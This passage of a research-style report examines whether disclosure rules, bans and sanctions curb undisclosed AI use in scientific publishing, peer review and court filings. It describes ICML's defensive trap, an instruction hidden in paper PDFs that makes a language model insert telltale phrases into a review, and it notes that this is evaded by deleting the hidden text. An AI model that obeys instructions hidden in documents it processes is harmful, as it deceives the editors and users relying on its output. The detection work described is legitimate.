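He and Bu also counted disclosures of AI use in a smaller collection of full texts. Software searched for passages that mentioned AI tools, and a language model discarded the ones about AI in experiments. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76, or about one in 1,000, disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. In that quarter, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

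Two-thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, but about 70% of the journals had one. Roughly the same split would result if authors ignored the policies completely. The comparison is rough because journals publish different numbers of papers, but it offers no sign that the policies made disclosure more likely. He and Bu are more hopeful, and think the rising rate may mean policies are guiding some researchers towards disclosure.

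Their method has several limits, which they acknowledge:

- They don't know when each journal adopted its policy. A journal that introduced one in December 2024 counts as having had it all along, although its authors wrote most of the papers earlier.
- Papers take months to appear, so even an effective policy would show up late in the data.
- Some of the AI use they counted may be polishing, which some journals don't require authors to report, so part of the 40-to-1 gap may involve no breach of the rules.

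A few journals also ask authors to disclose AI use in a cover letter or the submission system, where readers of the paper never see it.

The first two problems could hide a real effect. A better test is now possible because nearly 800 more journals had begun to require disclosure by October 2025. Researchers would need to find out when each journal changed its rules. They could then compare the change in disclosures at those journals with the change over the same period at journals whose rules stayed the same.

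He and Bu's study doesn't show why authors don't disclose their use of AI. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* emphasises the shame of admitting to using ChatGPT. He and Bu suggest shame as one explanation, alongside unclear rules and authors not knowing the rules exist, but they didn't test any of these explanations.

### A ban on AI in cancer journals' peer reviews

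A ban on AI use is stricter than a disclosure rule, and peer review is a good place to study bans because editors have the text of every review. A reviewer who submits a chatbot's verdict on a paper as their own misleads the editor, just as a contributor who submits undisclosed AI text misleads a newspaper.

In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI detector on 46,500 abstracts and 29,544 sets of reviewer comments from 2021 to 2024. The text came from submissions to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research, where both work. The detector wrongly flagged only four of the 12,908 sets of comments that reviewers wrote before ChatGPT was released.

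The journals banned generative AI from peer review in late 2023. The number of flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of that year, then began to climb again. Evanko and Di Natale describe this as a drop of more than 50%, but a fall from 46 to 34 is a drop of 26%. If the numbers are right, the change is small enough to be due to chance.

In 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 reviews (4.8%). That is an average of 87 a quarter, nearly twice the number just before the ban. The ban didn't stop the growth, though AI use might have grown faster without it. The detector flagged 23% of abstracts that year, so reviewers used AI much less than authors did. But authors have different reasons for using AI, such as writing in a second language, so the gap can't be attributed to the ban.

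### A ban with a trap at ICML

ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, combined a ban on AI for some reviewers with a way of detecting its use and a severe penalty. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, who organised the 2026 conference, describe the approach in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). They assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. Policy A banned language models entirely, and Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish the review. Reviewers were assigned Policy A only if they had asked for it or said they would accept either.

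The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF rather than rely on an AI-text detector. The instruction, which only a language model would pick up, was to include two phrases in the review, chosen at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. Any particular pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being chosen, so a reviewer who read the paper personally and never saw the instruction was very unlikely to use both phrases by coincidence. In trials, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

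The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked each review, and the organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at one in 10,000. They deleted the reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of having their own paper considered, and the conference rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, but the total includes Policy B reviews, which the organisers didn't penalise. The rate under Policy A, where reviewers had promised to avoid AI, must therefore be higher. It would be about 2% if half of all reviews came under Policy A. The trap also missed anyone who reworded the chatbot's answer or removed the hidden text.

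These reviewers broke the ban even though ICML's *LLM Policy* had warned them that a violation could get their own papers rejected, and the trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Presumably some hadn't heard about the trap and others thought nobody would check. The results can't show how many reviewers the threat deterred, because ICML had no comparison group that faced a ban without a penalty. A fall in detected violations at the next conference would suggest deterrence, but reviewers might only have learned to remove the hidden text.

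### A signed promise at NeurIPS

The position-paper track at NeurIPS, which rejected 178 submissions after screening them with Pangram, also provides a before-and-after comparison. For 2026 its organisers introduced a rule that people must write the papers and may use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The rule included a warning that papers violating it might be rejected, but didn't mention a detector.

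NeurIPS (2026) published Pangram's segment-by-segment results for this track and for another one, on datasets and evaluations, to which the rule did not apply.

| Track | Share of papers with at least half their segments flagged, 2025 | The same, 2026 | Share with at least 90% flagged, 2025 | The same, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers | 28.5% | 70.5% | 11.9% | 42.7% |
| Datasets and evaluations | 5.6% | 43.7% | 0.8% | 9.3% |

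Heavy AI use rose sharply in the position-paper track in the same year that authors had to promise to avoid it. On the looser measure, it rose by about 42 percentage points in that track and 38 in the other, so the promise had no visible effect. The two tracks attract different papers and authors, and heavy use might have risen even more without the promise. But if the promise were a strong deterrent, the rise in the position-paper track should have been smaller.

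The organisers then divided the papers into shorter segments to get a more precise score, and rejected 77 that scored at least 90%. They rejected a further 79 that scored at least 80% and had another warning sign, such as an author who had submitted several papers alone. They lowered the threshold to 50% for authors who had denied using AI or left out the declaration, and rejected another 22 papers on that basis.

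A score of 60% was therefore disqualifying for an author who had denied using AI, but not necessarily for one who had admitted to some use. Under its 2026 rules, ICLR likewise rejects papers that use AI extensively without disclosing it. These rules make hiding AI use riskier than disclosing it. A flat ban like Crikey's does the opposite, because a contributor who admits to using AI is certain to lose the article.

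The weakness is that an honest author whose paper scores 50% by mistake appears to have lied, and is treated more harshly for having truthfully declared no AI use. For another 123 papers, NeurIPS let authors defend themselves with a version history showing the text before and after AI edited it, but it normally allowed no appeal for the 178.

### Rising sanctions and rising numbers of court cases

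Courts have the harshest penalties and the longest record of using them. Willison (2025) recalls that he expected publicity about an early case to stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. When he wrote this on 25 May 2025, Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about hallucinated material had 116 entries, 20 of them from that month. It has grown twentyfold since. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 decisions a year later, and Vaquill AI (2026) noted the total again in October.

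| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | | Willison |
| 29 December 2025 | About 712 | 2.7 | Bloomberg Law |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 | Vaquill AI |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 | Robert |

Sanctions rose over the same period. In April 2025 Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York, wrote that they tended to range from $1,500 to $5,000. By December, Bloomberg Law had reported a $15,500 fine in Oregon and an Illinois order requiring a law firm and one of its partners to pay their opponents $59,500. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes a court that ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

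Many people conclude that the earlier, smaller fines failed. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, observes that modest fines and embarrassing orders did not slow the problem's spread. Judge Anna Manasco argued in Johnson v. Dunn that if fines and public embarrassment worked, she would not have had so many cases to cite, according to Yellowhammer News' *Federal judge issues scathing order against three Alabama attorneys*. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers pay attention.

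They may be right that small fines are too weak, but the number of cases can't prove it. A list of people who broke a rule leaves out everyone whom the penalty persuaded to follow it. The total could also have grown for at least three reasons:

- Lawyers and people representing themselves became more careless.
- They were as careful as before, but more of them used AI.
- Opponents and judges checked more citations and found more of the fakes.

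Separating these would require knowing how many filings people wrote with AI's help each year and how many of those anyone checked, and nobody has either number. If AI-assisted filings tripled while known cases of errors doubled, the rate of known errors would have fallen by a third.

Checking has probably increased. Courts now sometimes blame lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's fake citations. According to ABA Journal's *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics*, judges in at least two cases refused to award fees or other relief to lawyers who hadn't pointed out the errors. Lawyers who point them out can ask the court to make the other side pay for their time.

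Higher penalties can therefore increase the number of fake cases that courts hear about. A $59,500 award frightens careless lawyers, but it also shows other firms that looking for fake cases can pay. Lawyers would file fewer fakes, but courts would hear about a larger share of them, so the number they hear about could rise even if the sanctions were working.

### The apparent fall in 2026

The same problem makes a fall in cases hard to interpret. Charlotin's figures for 2026 fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth when Robert interviewed him in November. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. This is plausible, since newer models invent fewer references, and it would mean that engineers did more than judges to reduce the problem.

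Some of the fall may disappear as more decisions are added to the database. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 decisions for earlier years. But the database had only about 712 entries at the end of 2025, so more than 230 decisions from those years were apparently still missing. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 grows by the same proportion, it will reach about 500, more than the first quarter has now. The first quarter's count may grow too, though there has already been more time to add its decisions.

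The British barrister Matthew Lee knew of only two or three UK cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to make the problem insignificant. By October 2026 his collection, which includes suspected cases, had 100 entries, and he wrote that he had been wrong.

The number of fake cases could also fall without AI-assisted briefs becoming accurate. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. These are harder to spot than a nonexistent case, so a shift towards them would lower the count even if the total number of errors stayed the same.

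Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would test sanctions somewhat better. Both groups use similar AI tools, but courts mostly let self-represented people off with a warning, and no bar association can suspend them. If heavy sanctions deter lawyers, cases involving lawyers should grow more slowly than those involving self-represented people. Vaquill AI counted 14 US cases involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026. The comparison also needs comparable yearly figures for self-represented people, and it could mislead if the two groups' use of AI grew at different speeds.

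### Lawyers who did it again

Repeat offenders are a useful test of whether sanctions deter, because a sanction should have its strongest effect on the person who receives it. Raja Rajan, a New Jersey lawyer, paid $2,500 for citing fake cases and then filed another AI-written brief with fake citations on 20 February 2026. Judge Kai Scott fined him $5,000. Rajan had asked for a "modest deterrent penalty" of $950, arguing that he had already paid more than $73,500 in sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI*.

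Rajan told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*A federal judge sanctioned a Cherry Hill attorney for filing a brief*, 2026) that he was short of time, had one chatbot write the brief, and then asked a different one to verify the citations. If his account is accurate, he hadn't simply ignored the first fine, but his method of checking was unreliable. A larger fine might have made him more anxious without teaching him to look up each case in a legal database.

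Steven Feldman, whose client lost a trademark suit by default, filed a brief with a false citation after the opposing lawyers had pointed out the same kind of error in his first motion. Judge Failla wrote that neither court orders nor the threat of sanctions had dissuaded him, according to Law360. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a lawyer before the Alabama Supreme Court who broke his promise not to repeat such an error.

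These cases show that a warning or a small fine doesn't always work, but not how often it fails, because lawyers who learn from a sanction don't make the news again. Pfefferkorn found only five lawyers who appeared in more than one of the 114 cases she studied up to October 2025, but most of the cases were recent, so the lawyers had had little time to repeat the mistake.

Courts are also more likely to catch someone the second time. Gordon Rees, a large American firm that had already apologised for one filing full of hallucinations, faced a new accusation in February 2026. Patrice (2026), in *Am Law 100 Firm Accused of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations*, points out that opponents now have a strong incentive to check all of the firm's citations, including merely debatable ones. This scrutiny may deter more effectively than the original penalty because it raises the chance of exposure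 in every later case.

Nobody seems to have published a study that measures the effects of sanctions. A study could compare random samples of later briefs from lawyers who were fined and lawyers who were only warned for similar errors. Random sampling would avoid the bias from extra scrutiny. For now, the argument over how severe sanctions should be rests mostly on judges' impressions. EDRM published an article questioning whether severe public sanctions, which can end a career, are the right response to a handful of false citations.

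### Automatic reference checks

Checking references before filing or publication can catch fake ones even when the author doesn't know about them or fear a penalty. If every journal ran a check that caught 80% of the papers with fake references, the rate that Topaz and colleagues found in early 2026 would fall from one paper in 277 to about one in 1,400. To achieve the same reduction, deterrence would have to change the behaviour of four out of five careless authors, many of whom don't know that they have a fake reference.

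The check can also deter, because it raises the chance of exposure. An author who expects the journal to look up every reference has a strong reason to check them all before submitting.

Cancer journals have had encouraging results with a similar check on images. Evanko reports that the American Association for Cancer Research used an AI tool to look for duplicated images in papers it was about to accept. The tool found real duplications in 195 of 1,367 manuscripts (14%), and the journals could deal with them before publication with little manual work, whether they were deliberate or accidental.

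Some journals and conferences check references, but there is less evidence of what the checks achieve. Publishers told Nature that they were seeing more fabricated citations in submissions and taking steps against them. ICLR's organisers screened more than 700,000 citations, and one journal editor rejected a quarter of the submissions she received in a month because of fake references. These checks clearly stopped some bad papers. No journal seems to have measured the rate of fake references in its published papers before and after it started checking, which would show how many still get through.

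The main drawback is false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of real references, and each paper has 39 of them, the median in Sakai and colleagues' sample, an editor would have to resolve about two false alarms for every five papers. That is manageable because the author can simply send the source. Someone wrongly flagged by an AI-text detector has no such easy way to prove their innocence.

Developers can now compare these tools on a shared set of examples. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* describes CiteAudit, an open checker released with 6,475 real and 2,967 fake citations. The fakes range from one changed word in a title to invented authors and DOIs. Nearly a third of the citations are fake, far more than in a typical paper, so a tool whose flags are usually right on this set could still produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use.

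Charlotin has built PelAIkan, a checker for legal filings, and offers to demonstrate it to interested firms. No figures seem to exist on whether firms that use such software file fewer fake citations. Any such software has to retrieve the actual record of each case. Asking a second chatbot, as Rajan did, only adds another source of error.

Courts can combine prevention with punishment. In Lnu v. Blanche, the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers and required their firm to certify its filings for two years, according to Vaquill AI. The Fifth Circuit considered but rejected an AI certification rule for everyone. The Ninth Circuit's narrower requirement puts the extra work on a firm that has already shown it needs it, but doesn't prevent first mistakes at other firms.

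Software could also check a brief's quotations against the published decision, but a person still has to read the decision to judge whether it supports the argument.

A reference check does not reveal who wrote the text. It may make undisclosed AI use harder to discover, because an author who runs the check privately can remove fake references before anyone else sees them.
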